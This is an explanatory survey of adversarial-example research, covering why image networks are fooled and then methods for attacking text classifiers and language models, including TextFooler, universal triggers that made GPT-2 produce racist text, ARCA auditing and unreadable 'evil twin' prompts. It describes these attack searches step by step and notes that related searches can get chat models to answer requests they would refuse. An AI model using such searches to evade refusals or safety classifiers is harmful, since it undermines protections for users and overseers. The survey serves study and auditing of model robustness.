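By 2019, only adversarial training and the certified methods had held up, and both lowered accuracy on clean images. That loss is hard to explain if adversarial examples are simply a defect, since repairing a defect shouldn't make the network less accurate. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that networks use patterns that really do predict the class, though people can't see them and small changes to the image can reverse them.

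They called these patterns non-robust features. Treat a feature as a function $\phi(x)$ that returns a number, with two classes labelled $y = 1$ and $y = -1$. The feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label, and robust if it still does after the attacker's worst change:

$$\text{useful: } \mathbb{E}\big[y\,\phi(x)\big] > 0 \qquad\qquad \text{robust: } \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta\in S}\, y\,\phi(x+\delta)\Big] > 0$$

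A faint texture that averages 0.2 in pictures of cats and −0.2 in pictures of dogs helps to tell them apart. If an attacker can shift its value by 0.3 without visibly changing the picture, the texture is useful but not robust.

Their main experiment tested whether adversarial perturbations contain such features. They took an image of, say, a dog and altered it slightly so that a network classified it as a cat. They then labelled the altered image "cat" and did the same for the rest of the training set, using various wrong classes. To a person, nearly every label in the new set looks wrong. They trained a new network on this set alone and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled images.

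The new network classified them well. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes the wider conclusion but describes the network's accuracy as comparable to that of networks trained on natural images. The network can't have learned what a cat looks like from the animals visible in the training images labelled "cat", because most of them weren't cats. Only the perturbation linked those images, so the perturbations must have contained patterns that also occur in real pictures of cats.

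In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues removed the non-robust features from a training set and trained networks on it in the ordinary way. According to *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), these networks were much less vulnerable to new adversarial examples but also less accurate on natural images. This would explain why defences reduce accuracy, since a robust network cannot use some of the evidence that an ordinary one uses. It would also explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. Two networks trained on similar data learn the same faint patterns, so an attacker who alters those patterns fools both.

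This is stronger evidence about transfer than Goodfellow and colleagues had in 2014, when they suggested that networks resemble the same linear classifier. The two accounts complement each other. The linear account explains how many small changes add up to a large one, and the feature account explains why the weights of different networks point in similar directions. The experiment shows that perturbations contain enough predictive patterns to train a network, but it doesn't prove that every adversarial example works this way. Part of each perturbation could still exploit quirks of the network that made it.

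The patterns may or may not belong to the objects themselves. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* suggests that people may miss them because our eyesight is too coarse or because we can't take in fine detail spread over a whole picture. A faint pattern could also be a by-product of the camera or the dataset, and would then predict labels only on similar data. The paper also mentions that people agree with a network's labels for some adversarial images well above chance. But the reanalysed study of evolved images showed that this is a low bar, and conspicuous pictures like those provide little evidence of whether people respond to faint perturbations.

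### Distance and crowding

Geometry gives a reason to expect adversarial examples even without special features in the data. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to a photograph of 150,528 values moves it a distance of about 38.8. If a classifier gets 99% of such noisy copies right and its boundary is flat, as in the smoothing proof, the nearest error is only 0.1 × Φ⁻¹(0.99) = 0.23 from the original, about 167 times closer than a typical noisy copy. A curved boundary doesn't help much, because a classical theorem about Gaussian distributions implies that at least half of the noisy copies then lie within 0.23 of an error. For a flat boundary to be even a tenth as far away as a typical noisy copy, the error rate on noisy copies would have to be about $10^{-329}$.

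So a network can classify almost all randomly noisy images correctly and still misclassify points very close to every image. The same arithmetic explains why training on noise helped Goodfellow and colleagues so little. Even if a network classified 99.9% of digits correctly under noise of 0.25 per pixel, a flat boundary would be only 0.77 from the image, and their fast gradient sign step has a length of 7.

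The geometric argument accounts for how near the errors are but not for their direction, so it can't explain transfer by itself. It also takes the error rate on noisy images as given, leaving the other explanations to explain where that error comes from.

A more recent explanation looks inside the network. Superposition is the idea that a network represents more features than it has dimensions to hold them, so that the features overlap. With three features and only two dimensions, the best arrangement points them 120 degrees apart. Reading off the first feature then gives

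$$x_1 - 0.5\,x_2 - 0.5\,x_3$$

An attacker who raises the other two features by 0.1 each can lower this reading by 0.1 without changing the first feature. In a large network, if 1,000 other features each overlap with the first by only 0.05, changing each of them by 0.01 can shift the reading by 0.5. This is the linear argument of 2014 again, with crowding explaining why the unwanted weights exist.

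*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) found that changing the amount of superposition in toy models changed how robust they were, and that making them more robust changed the amount of superposition. There is no known way to control superposition directly in real networks, so the paper could test only the effect of robustness on superposition there. It concludes that superposition is at least one cause of adversarial examples and perhaps the main one. For real networks, it is plausible but unproved that superposition is a cause at all. If robust training reduces both vulnerability and superposition, superposition may accompany the vulnerability without causing it. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) studies the same link with toy models and public datasets.

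Superposition would explain why robust networks have to be so large, which the feature account leaves unexplained. If crowding lets a small network hold more features, a network that can't crowd them must be larger to hold the same number. But superposition alone doesn't predict that a network trained only on mislabelled adversarial images would recognise real cats. Ilyas and colleagues' second experiment fits either account, because removing the faint patterns from the data also leaves the network with fewer features to hold.

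### Robust accuracy by late 2026

Researchers now compare robust image classifiers mainly on RobustBench, a public ranking that scores each network by its accuracy under AutoAttack. In September 2026, *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* still described AutoAttack as the benchmark's standard tool.

| Data | Permitted change | Robust networks listed |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Up to 8/255 per pixel value | 98 |
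| CIFAR-10 | L2 norm of up to 0.5 | 20 |
| CIFAR-100 (similar pictures in 100 classes) | Up to 8/255 per pixel value | 38 |
| ImageNet | Up to 4/255 per pixel value | 30 |

The newest CIFAR-10 entries dated from 2024, so the ranking had gone at least a year and a half without a new one. For comparison, Mądry and colleagues reached 45.8% accuracy in 2017 under changes of 8/255.

New defences still appear, mostly as additions to adversarial training. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) describes one that strengthens some of a network's internal signals and weakens others. It improved a small adversarially trained network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 4.99% against a combined set of attacks. Accuracy on clean images fell modestly, which the paper describes as a common trade-off. *VanillaBench* estimates this loss by comparing robust networks with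 the most accurate ordinary ones, but the ordinary networks often have different designs, so part of the accuracy gap is unrelated to robustness.

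## 2019 to 2026: whether altered text still means the same

A change to an image can be too small to see, but readers can see any change to a text, and some changes alter the right answer. If the model changes its answer to match, it has made no mistake, but an automatic count still records a successful attack.

Some classifiers decide whether one sentence follows from another. For example, "A kid is running" follows from "A kid with a red hat is running". If an attacker changes "A kid is running" to "A child is running", it still follows, and a classifier that answers otherwise is wrong. If she changes it to "A girl is running", it no longer follows, because the kid may be a boy, and the classifier should change its answer. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) gives the change to "girl" as an example of the errors made by the attack it presents.

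Whether an attack is valid depends on the task as well as the words. In a film review the same change would be harmless, since "the girl is wonderful" is as positive as "the kid is wonderful". In other tasks, even a true synonym can change the correct class. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, imagine a classifier that separates modern English from early modern English. Changing "why" to "wherefore" keeps the meaning of a passage but may change its class.

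### Replacing words until BERT gives a wrong answer

Jin and colleagues called their attack TextFooler. Its main target was BERT, a language model that learns by filling in words hidden from it and that researchers then train further for a particular task. The attacker needs only the probabilities that the classifier returns:

1. Delete each word in turn and measure how far the probability of the correct class falls. If the deletion changes the classifier's answer, add the rise in the new class's probability.
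2. Start with the word that has the highest score, leaving out function words such as "the" and "when".
3. Collect its 50 nearest neighbours in the synonym embeddings that the genetic attack of 2018 had used, and keep those with the same part of speech.
4. Try each candidate in the text. Drop it if a sentence encoder, a network that turns a sentence into a list of numbers, rates the new text as too different from the old one.
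5. If any remaining candidate fools the classifier, use the one that keeps the text most similar and stop. Otherwise use the one that lowers the correct class's probability most, and go on to the next word.

*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) uses BERT itself to generate the replacements. The attack ranks words in much the same way, but hides each word instead of deleting it. It then runs the sentence, with every word visible, once through an ordinary copy of BERT and takes the most probable words at each position. If "cat" were hidden in "I like the cat", "dog" would fit just as well, but leaving "cat" visible keeps BERT's suggestions closer to the original. BERT splits rare words into pieces, so for those the attack tries combinations of pieces and uses BERT to rank them by how natural they are.

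Like older embeddings, BERT often fails to separate a word from its opposite, so Li and colleagues used a dictionary to remove antonyms, but only for sentiment tasks.

The table gives BERT's accuracy before and after each attack and, in brackets, the share of words changed. SNLI and MNLI are collections of sentence pairs like the one about the kid, and the attacker changed only the second sentence of each pair.

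| Task | Before | After TextFooler | After BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 90.9% | 13.6% (6.1%) | 11.4% (4.4%) |
| AG's News topics | 94.2% | 12.5% (22.0%) | 10.6% (15.4%) |
| Fake news | 97.8% | 19.3% (11.7%) | 15.5% (1.1%) |
| SNLI | 89.4% | 4.0% (18.5%) | 7.4% (12.4%) |
| MNLI | 85.1% | 9.6% (15.2%) | 7.9% (8.8%) |

Jin and colleagues also tried replacing the same share of words chosen at random, a comparison missing from the 2016 attack on film reviews. BERT still classified 80.8% of the news articles and 59.2% of the SNLI pairs correctly, so most of the attack's success comes from finding the important words.

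Both groups asked people to read the altered texts. Two judges gave altered and original texts the same class for 92% of short film-review sentences and 85% of SNLI pairs. For BERT-Attack, Li and colleagues used three judges, whose accuracy fell from 91% on original film reviews to 85% on altered ones, and from 90% to 70% on MNLI, so the attack had changed or blurred the right answer in about a fifth of the MNLI pairs.

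One of their printed examples has this fault. The original pair was "Some rooms have balconies" and "All of the rooms have balconies off of them", which the dataset labels a contradiction. The attack changed "Some" to "Many", and BERT switched from "contradiction" to "neutral". Neither "some" nor "many" literally rules out "all", so "neutral" is a defensible label for both versions.

### Holding the attacks to readers' standards

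Michel and colleagues required an attack on a translation system to damage the output more than the input. Morris and colleagues later described four kinds of constraint for text attacks in general, illustrating them with a line of Shakespeare, "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?"

| Constraint | What it requires | A change that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Semantics | The meaning stays the same | "a winter's day" |
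| Grammaticality | The change adds no grammatical errors | "Shall I compares thee" |
| Overlap | Few characters change | "a 5umm3r's day" |
| Non-suspicion | Readers do not suspect tampering | "Am I gonna compare thee" |

Morris and colleagues then tested TextFooler and the genetic attack of Alzantot and colleagues. They asked people whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and proposed an average of 4 as the pass mark. Earlier studies had often asked how similar two texts were, but people may call two sentences similar even when one different word changes the meaning. TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack's 2.70. A grammar checker found that 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of the genetic attack's had more errors than the originals. Some were errors that people rarely make, as when "A grating, emaciated flick"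 became "A grates, lanky flick". Judges who saw a mixture of real and altered sentences told them apart 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Next they kept TextFooler's search but raised its minimum similarities, using people's ratings to set them at 0.9 between the old and new word and 0.98 between the old and new text, where 1 means identical. They also rejected any change that added a grammatical error. The average rating for meaning rose to about 4. Across five datasets, the attack's success rate against BERT fell from 85.0–95.1% to 5.3–14.8%.

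The limit on word similarity caused most of that fall. Without it, the success rate rose back to between 52.9% and 87.1%, while removing the grammar checker made almost no difference. A fixed limit also rejects replacements that readers would have accepted, so the low success rates don't prove that valid examples are equally rare. Morris and colleagues concluded that language classifiers are relatively robust to existing synonym attacks, and left open how well BERT would withstand careful paraphrases.

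Not every attacker has to meet all four constraints. Someone who submits a plagiarised essay needs correct grammar, because a teacher will read it. Morris and colleagues contrast this with a person who distributes an illegal copy of a document, whose readers know it has been altered and do not mind as long as they can follow the content. The recipient of a spam email likewise has to understand the offer, but the email may be clumsy. The spam of 2004, with its lists of padding words, was clumsier than TextFooler's output. Jia and Liang had also observed that for spam detection, resistance to attack can be a goal in itself, apart from testing whether a model understands language.

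For attacks on a spam filter, the true success rate is probably between the strict and original rates. The strict rates exclude ungrammatical messages that would still convey the offer, while the original rates include messages in which a replacement changes the offer, which are useless to a spammer.

### Separating the permitted changes from the search

TextFooler's higher reported success rate than the genetic attack came from looser rules about which replacements were allowed. Jin and colleagues reported that TextFooler fooled an LSTM on 99.7% of IMDB reviews, compared with 97.0% for the genetic attack, but the two attacks differed in both their rules and their search methods. Morris and colleagues gave both searches the same rules and ran them against BERT on short film-review sentences. The genetic search succeeded more often, by 95.0% to 91.1% under TextFooler's rules and by 12.0% to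 10.6% under the strict rules. TextFooler's search was faster, needing 77 queries per text under its own rules, compared with 3,226 for the genetic search.

Zang, Qi and colleagues (2019), in *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization*, built their attack around the same separation. They chose which replacements to allow using sememes, which linguists define as the smallest units of meaning. The HowNet database describes over 100,000 English and Chinese words using about 2,000 sememes. One word may replace another if they share a part of speech and a sense of one has exactly the same sememes as a sense of the other. This rule gives more candidates than a thesaurus such as WordNet, which has no synonyms for many words, and should allow fewer antonyms than embeddings do.

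For the search, they adapted particle swarm optimisation, a method modelled on flocking birds. Sixty versions of the text, called particles, each begin with one random replacement. Each particle keeps a record of its own best version so far, meaning the one to which the classifier gives the highest probability of the wrong class. The program also records the best version that any particle has found. In each round a particle copies some words from these two versions and may make a new random replacement. For each word, a number $v$ controls the chance of copying, $1/(1+e^{-v})$, and the program updates it by

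$$v \leftarrow \omega v + (1-\omega)\big[I(p, x) + I(g, x)\big]$$

Here $x$ is the particle's current word, $p$ is the word in the same position in the particle's own best version, $g$ is the word in that position in the best version overall, and $\omega$ falls from 0.8 to 0.2 during the search. The paper defines $I$ as 1 when two words match and −1 when they differ, which would make a particle least likely to copy the words it lacks. The opposite signs fit the method's purpose.

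Zang and colleagues tested combinations of three sets of permitted replacements and three search methods. Their own combination fooled the classifiers more often than earlier attacks, and it fooled an LSTM on every IMDB review it tried. People judged the attacks' validity, and Zang and colleagues described their attack as only comparable to the earlier ones on that measure.

### Examples written by people

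People might be better than programs at finding valid examples. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) asked 43 people to alter 170 IMDB reviews so that RoBERTa, a model of the same type as BERT, would misjudge their sentiment. The participants could replace words but not add or delete any, and had to preserve meaning and grammar. The screen coloured each word by its importance to the classifier and showed the classifier's new answer after every round of changes. Other people then rated the results. In the table, BAE is another attack that takes its replacements from BERT, and SememePSO is the attack by Zang and colleagues.

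| Attacker | Fooled the classifier | Successful examples that kept their sentiment | Texts with added grammatical errors | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.8% | 58% | 34.7% | 10.9 |
| Genetic attack | 38.2% | 86% | 37.1% | 3,558 |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 56.5% | 515 |
| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 92.4% | 293 |
| SememePSO | 100% | 82% | 22.4% | 140,956 |

When the participants did not have to preserve meaning or grammar, they fooled the classifier 86% of the time. When they had to preserve both, they did worse than TextFooler at fooling the classifier and at keeping the sentiment. One reason may be that they could type any word, while most programs chose from lists of related words. Raters found the successful examples about equally natural whether a person or a program had written them.

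Mozes and colleagues emphasised how few queries people needed. Their count leaves out the queries used to produce the colouring, about one per word. A typical IMDB review has more than 200 words, so the full count would be close to BAE's.

TextFooler kept the sentiment of 93% of these reviews, yet Morris and colleagues found that it often changed the meaning of texts. Both results can be right, because a program can reverse one sentence in a long review without changing the right answer. For example, one reviewer called a film "one of the dullest movies" he or she had seen. TextFooler changed "dullest" to "neatest", which reversed the sentence, but raters still gave the review the lowest possible sentiment score because the rest of it was hostile. In a pair of short sentences, such a reversal is much more likely to change the right answer.

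### How many examples survive checking

*Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) applied 14 attack methods to five tasks from GLUE, a standard set of language tests, and filtered the results. It reported that around 90% of the machine-made examples changed the meaning or misled human readers too. The paper's own breakdown doesn't support so strong a claim, because automatic filters had removed 60% to 80% of the examples before anyone read them. The filters rejected examples that failed to fool two other models or changed more than 15% of the words, but an example that fools only one model may still be valid.

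Five people then labelled each remaining example. An example survived if at least four of them agreed on a label and it matched the original. Between 30% and 40% failed because too few people agreed, and another 20% to 30% failed because the agreed label differed from the original. People therefore rejected 50% to 70% of the examples, a poor result for the attacks given that the filters had already removed the most heavily altered texts. TextBugger, an attack that misspells important words, produced the largest share of surviving examples on three of the five tasks.

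Newer models scored much lower on the surviving examples than on ordinary ones. DeBERTa averaged 92.7% on the ordinary GLUE tasks and 60.9% on the adversarial set. BERT fell from 85.8% to 33.7%, partly because Wang and colleagues kept machine-made examples only if they fooled versions of BERT and RoBERTa. The set also contains difficult questions that people wrote from scratch. DeBERTa answered 74.9% of the misspelled examples correctly but only 22.8% of the questions from one such human-written collection. The average therefore reflects both sensitivity to small changes and the difficulty of the human-written questions.

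### Language models as classifiers, 2025 and 2026

A large language model can classify text from an instruction alone. Sultana, Rashid and colleagues tested GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B in this role in *From Insight to Exploit* (2025). Both models date from 2024 and are well behind the strongest models of late 2026. PromptAttack uses fixed instructions to have a language model add typing errors, swap synonyms or paraphrase. It succeeded at most 1.15% of the time against either model on any of five datasets.

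Sultana and colleagues then made the attack rely more on language models. One model explains why the target probably gave its answer, a second turns that explanation into instructions specific to the text, and a third follows them to rewrite it. A fourth scores how similar the rewrite is to the original. If the target still answers correctly or the similarity is too low, the process repeats, up to eight times. The attacker sees only the target's answers, not its probabilities.

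| Task | Success against GPT-4o | Success against Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Spam text messages | 51.5% | 63.5% |
| Other spam | 47.4% | 61.3% |
| Hate speech | 96.8% | 98.9% |
| Toxic comments | 75.0% | 86.0% |
| False news statements | 65.5% | 100% |

These success rates depend on the similarity scores, but Sultana and colleagues found faults when they read the rewritten texts. Hateful and toxic comments had often become less aggressive. The success rate on hate speech was above 96% against both models, but some of those successes may be rewrites that were no longer hateful and that the classifier labelled correctly. Some false news statements had gained fictional scenarios but still received high similarity scores. In the spam, placeholders had replaced many links and phone numbers, and if a spammer put real ones back, the classifier might recognise the message as spam. Guided rewriting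 worked far better than typing errors or synonyms, but it is unclear how many of the rewritten texts still deserved their original label.

Smaller classifiers remain easy to fool, at least by automatic measures. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, 2026) describes GAversary, a genetic attack that cut one sentiment classifier's accuracy from 76.8% to 5.8%, compared with 27.6% for BAE. But GAversary changed nearly twice as many words as BAE and had no rules about parts of speech or similarity of meaning. As with TextFooler in 2019, some of the gain may come from the looser rules.

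Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-ATTACK*, trained the attacker instead of giving it fixed rules. Their attacker is a copy of BERT that proposes replacements and earns a reward for each one:

$$r = \alpha\,\big[C(y \mid x) - C(y \mid x')\big] + (1-\alpha)\,\text{sim}(x, x')$$

Here $C(y \mid x)$ is the target's confidence in the correct answer $y$ for the original text $x$, $x'$ is the altered text, and $\alpha$ sets the weight given to fooling the target relative to keeping the text similar. The trained attacker cut the accuracy of BERT classifiers on SNLI and MNLI to about 2% within 20 queries per text, not counting the queries it made during training. In one example it changed the full stop after "people" to a "g", and BERT no longer classified the second sentence as following from the first. Any reader would still understand the altered sentence. The evidence that the meaning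 stays the same is weaker for changes of whole words, because the similarity score comes from the same sentence encoder that TextFooler used, and Jin and colleagues had warned that this encoder is less sensitive to changes of meaning in sentences as short as these.

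## 2019 to 2026: input searches against language models and image generators

He and Glass ran a separate search for every reply they wanted from a dialogue network. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019), Wallace, Feng and colleagues looked for an attack that anyone could reuse. Their triggers are short token sequences that work on many texts, much as a universal perturbation works on many photographs. Only the person who finds the trigger needs access to a model.

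### One trigger for many texts

Let $a$ be the trigger, $t$ a text from some dataset, and $\tilde y$ the wrong answer the attacker wants. She looks for the trigger with the lowest average loss:

$$\arg\min_{a}\; \mathbb{E}_{t}\big[L(\tilde y,\, f(a;t))\big]$$

The search works as follows:

1. Choose a length and fill the trigger with copies of the word "the".
2. Put the trigger in front of every text in a batch, and compute the loss for the wrong answer.
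3. Backpropagate, and average the gradient at each trigger position over the batch.
4. Use HotFlip's estimate to rank every token in the vocabulary as a replacement at each position, and keep the best few.
5. Go through the positions from left to right, run the model with these candidates, and keep the triggers with the lowest real loss.
6. Take a new batch and repeat.

The averaging in the third step makes the trigger universal, because a swap that helps on one review and hurts on the next gets a poor score.

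Wallace and colleagues first attacked a classifier of film-review sentences, and excluded words that express sentiment from their search. The search returned "zoning tapping fiennes". Putting these three words in front of positive sentences lowered the classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. A single word lowered it to 46%, and ten words lowered it to 13%.

They then added one word to the second sentence of SNLI pairs, where a classifier decides whether that sentence follows from the first. They used two networks to search for the words and a third only to test whether the attack transferred. The table shows the average drop in accuracy, in percentage points, over the five best words for each class.

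| Right answer | First network | Second network | Third network (not used in the search) |
|---|---|---|---|
| It follows | 88.7 | 89.0 | 90.3 |
| Neither | 80.9 | 63.7 | 64.1 |
| It contradicts | 8.0 | 18.2 | 19.4 |

The top row counts the original label as right even when the extra word changes the right answer, so the classifiers' losses there may be less severe than they look. "Nobody" in front of a sentence reads like a negation, and even "championship", another of the five words, introduces something the first sentence doesn't mention. A contradiction more often remains a contradiction after a word is added, and the classifiers lost far less accuracy on those examples.

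Still, the networks seem to have relied on single words. "Nobody" was the word most strongly associated with contradictions in the training data. Wallace and colleagues also tried words chosen only for such an association, without a search, and "tv" cut one network's accuracy on sentences that follow from the premise to 1.45%.

For the SQuAD reading test, "Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP" chose a fixed answer for each type of question and put it inside the trigger. For "where" questions the answer was "new york", and the search chose the words around it. An attack succeeded only if the system returned exactly that answer. The paper built the triggers using BiDAF and tested them on three other systems.

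| Question | BiDAF | QANet | BiDAF with ELMo embeddings | BiDAF with letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why | 31.6% | 14.2% | 49.7% | 20.6% |
| Who | 48.3% | 21.9% | 4.2% | 15.4% |
| When | 44.0% | 20.8% | 31.4% | 18.0% |
| Where | 46.7% | 9.4% | 5.9% | 9.4% |

The paper's abstract gives a success rate of 72% for "why" questions. The researchers measured that rate on the ELMo system, after querying it repeatedly to find which words to delete from the trigger. On the system they built the trigger for, it succeeded on 31.6% of 155 questions.

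The words around the target answer mattered more than the answer itself. When Wallace and colleagues replaced "new york" with "los angeles" and left the rest of the trigger unchanged, the success rate on BiDAF rose slightly, to 49.2%. When they reduced each question to its question word, the triggers for "who", "when" and "where" worked every time. BiDAF evidently selected phrases of the right type in positions where an answer seemed likely, the same weakness that Jia and Liang had exploited with whole sentences.

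GPT-2 continues whatever text a user gives it, so no trigger can force one exact continuation after every input. Wallace and colleagues therefore aimed for a type of content, racist statements. They wrote thirty examples and searched for six tokens that made such statements more probable. With this trigger, 63 of 100 samples from the smallest GPT-2 contained an explicitly racist statement, as did 58% of samples from a version three times as large. One of the six tokens names a racial group, but that word alone produced explicit racism in only 2% of samples.

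Most of the triggers are gibberish, so they are easy to spot. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) reports triggers that fool classifiers and look natural to people.

### Using the search to find out what a model knows

A search for the words most likely to make a model answer wrongly can also find those most likely to make it answer correctly. *AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) used such a search to test what BERT and its relative RoBERTa had learned before anyone trained them for a particular task.

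Both models learn by filling in hidden words, so Shin and colleagues turned each task into a text with a blank. For sentiment, the text was a review, then a few trigger tokens, then the blank. They gave each class $y$ a set of words $V_y$, such as "marvelous" for positive reviews, and added up the model's probabilities for those words:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{w \in V_y} p(\text{blank} = w \mid x)$$

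The search then selected trigger tokens that raised the probability of the correct class across many labelled reviews. The best trigger for RoBERTa was "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally".

| Model | Hand-written prompt | Prompt found by search | Trained for the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 63.2% | 82.3% | 93.5% |
| RoBERTa | 85.2% | 91.4% | 96.7% |

Shin and colleagues also tested BERT on facts, such as the instrument a musician plays. Its top prediction was right for 31.1% of facts with hand-written prompts, 34.1% with the best prompts from an earlier automatic method, and 43.3% with prompts found by search. They concluded that BERT contains more facts than people had thought.

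Some of that gain may come from the prompt itself. The search could not put names or known answers into the trigger, but it used up to 1,000 known facts for each type of question, so the trigger could still reflect which answers were common. Shin and colleagues acknowledged that the prompts often just made the most common label more likely. For questions about a musician's genre, accuracy rose from 0.75% with the hand-written prompt to 55.42%, which suggests that the hand-written prompt had not made clear what sort of answer to give. For questions about which country or region a city is the capital of, the hand-written prompt was much more accurate, at 73.93% compared with 40.17%.

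A further test checked whether BERT was reading the answers or recalling them from memory. BERT answered correctly 90.73% of the time when a sentence stating the fact came before the prompt. The researchers then falsified the sentences, for instance by changing a Japanese actor's birthplace from Yokohama to Yorkshire, and counted the false answer as correct. An older system built for extracting facts stayed at about 58%, but BERT's score fell to 56.43% because it had been answering largely from memory.

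### Searching over mixtures of words

HotFlip and its descendants change one token at a time. *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021) presented a way to change all the tokens together by ordinary gradient descent.

Their attacker keeps a table $\Theta$ with one row for each position in the text and one column for each token in the vocabulary. A row holds scores, and a softmax turns them into probabilities. In place of a single token's embedding, the model receives a weighted mixture:

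$$\pi_{ij} = \frac{e^{(\Theta_{ij}+g_{ij})/T}}{\sum_v e^{(\Theta_{iv}+g_{iv})/T}}, \qquad e_i = \sum_j \pi_{ij}\, e(j)$$

Here $e(j)$ is the embedding of token $j$, $g$ is random noise that makes each draw different, and $T$ is a temperature. If three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0 after the noise is added, a temperature of 0.1 gives the first token over 99.99% of the weight, so the mixture is almost identical to that token's embedding. The mixture changes smoothly with $\Theta$, so backpropagation can compute gradients for the table.

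This also allowed Guo and colleagues to put the usual rules about grammar and meaning into the loss, as penalties for text to which a language model assigns low probability and for text whose internal representation differs from the original's. After 100 steps, the attacker draws real tokens from the table until a sample fools the classifier.

With up to 100 samples per text, the attack cut BERT's accuracy on AG's News from 95.1% to 2.5%, and on IMDB reviews from 93.0% to 3.0%. Tables optimised on GPT-2 also worked against BERT. Guo and colleagues sent BERT samples from these tables and saw only its answers, and its accuracy on AG's News fell to 8.8% after an average of 107 queries.

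They measured similarity of meaning with a sentence encoder, but their printed examples still change the meaning, a fault Morris and colleagues had found in earlier attacks. In a story about Turkey's talks with the European Commission, the attack replaced "European Commission" with "eurozone Union" and one mention of Turkey with "Barcelona", and the classifier moved the story from world news to business. In a sentence pair, it changed "no assigned value" to "varying assigned value", which reverses the claim. BERT's answer then changed from "contradiction" to "entailment", which may well be correct for the new sentence.

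### Searching for the input and the output together

Someone who wants to check a language model before release may not know which bad output to look for. Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, let the search choose the output as well as the prompt. The auditor writes a score $\phi(x,o)$ for the kind of behaviour she wants to find, such as a French prompt $x$ with an English continuation $o$. The search then maximises

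$$\phi(x,o) + \lambda \log p(o \mid x)$$

The second term is there because the model must produce $o$ when it picks its most probable token at every step. It will do so whenever $p(o \mid x)$ is above one half. That probability is the product of the probabilities of the tokens in $o$, so each token's probability must also be above one half, and no other token can be more probable at that step.

HotFlip's estimate fails for output tokens, because the gradient at an output token measures how it affects later tokens but not how likely the model was to produce it. For the last token, the model's part of the gradient is zero. The new algorithm, ARCA, computes the missing part exactly, since one forward pass gives the probability of every possible token at a position. It estimates the rest by averaging gradients over several random tokens, because an estimate from the current token alone is unreliable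 for tokens with very different embeddings. It then tests the best candidates on the model.

Jones and colleagues first fixed the output and searched only for a prompt that would produce it. When the outputs were the names of the 100 US senators, ARCA found a prompt for GPT-2 72% of the time, compared with 58% for AutoPrompt's search. The method of Guo and colleagues never exceeded 5%. For offensive three-token phrases, the rates were 58% for ARCA, 29% for AutoPrompt and 4% for Guo and colleagues' method, but these count only phrases for which at least one search succeeded. Across all the phrases, each method succeeded less than half the time.

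When the search could also choose the output, ARCA reliably found prompts without offensive words that led to offensive text, while AutoPrompt's search never did. ARCA also found French and German prompts with English continuations. These are less surprising given that all four words in one of the French prompts, "lieu chef tenant axe", are also English.

The auditor also needs an automatic way to score text, and the search can find text that fools the scoring method instead of the text the auditor wants. Jones and colleagues had this problem with a neural toxicity classifier, so they scored each word separately. This method is harder to fool but misses meaning that depends on several words. One prompt that passed as harmless already calls a politician "disrespectful".

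Jones and colleagues gave 100 of the prompts they had found on GPT-2 to the much larger GPT-3. It produced the same first token for half of them and something offensive for a fifth. As with He and Glass, a failed search does not guarantee that a model is safe, and Jones and colleagues listed such a guarantee among the problems they had not solved.

### Why unreadable prompts work

Most of these searches return strings that no person would write. In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) asked how closely such a string can reproduce the effect of an ordinary prompt. The question matters in practice because related searches can find strings that make a chat model answer requests it would otherwise refuse.

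They compared prompts by the responses they lead to. For an original prompt $p^*$ and a candidate $p$, the distance is

$$d(p^* \| p) = \mathbb{E}_{r \sim P(\cdot \mid p^*)}\big[\log P(r \mid p^*) - \log P(r \mid p)\big]$$

where $r$ is a response that the model gives to the original. Only the second term depends on $p$. The researchers therefore sampled 100 responses to the original prompt and searched for the prompt that made those responses most probable.

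For "Name two ways to aerate soil", the search found "Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno", at a distance of 3.7. GPT-4, asked to guess the prompt from the same responses, proposed "How can I aerate soil in my garden?", at a distance of 19.4. The comparison slightly favors the gibberish, since GPT-4 missed the number two. The gibberish is also only partly unreadable, since it still contains "aerate", "soil" and "ways". The searches that started from GPT-4's guess did best, while those that started from arbitrary tokens did only about as well as GPT-4.

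Melamed and colleagues tested 100 twins made for Vicuna on other models, and GPT-4 rated whether each response answered the original prompt. Gemini Pro got the top rating on 75, GPT-4 on 62 and Claude 3 Haiku on 36, compared with 71 for Vicuna. The surviving keywords presumably help, since any of these models could infer the topic from "aerate soil".

"Prompts have evil twins" describes unintelligible prompts, called twins, that make a language model respond much as it does to an ordinary prompt. Replacing one token with an "unknown" token usually changed the model's output more for a twin than for the ordinary prompt. This was evidence against the researchers' earlier suspicion that a few keywords produced a twin's effect and the other tokens were noise.

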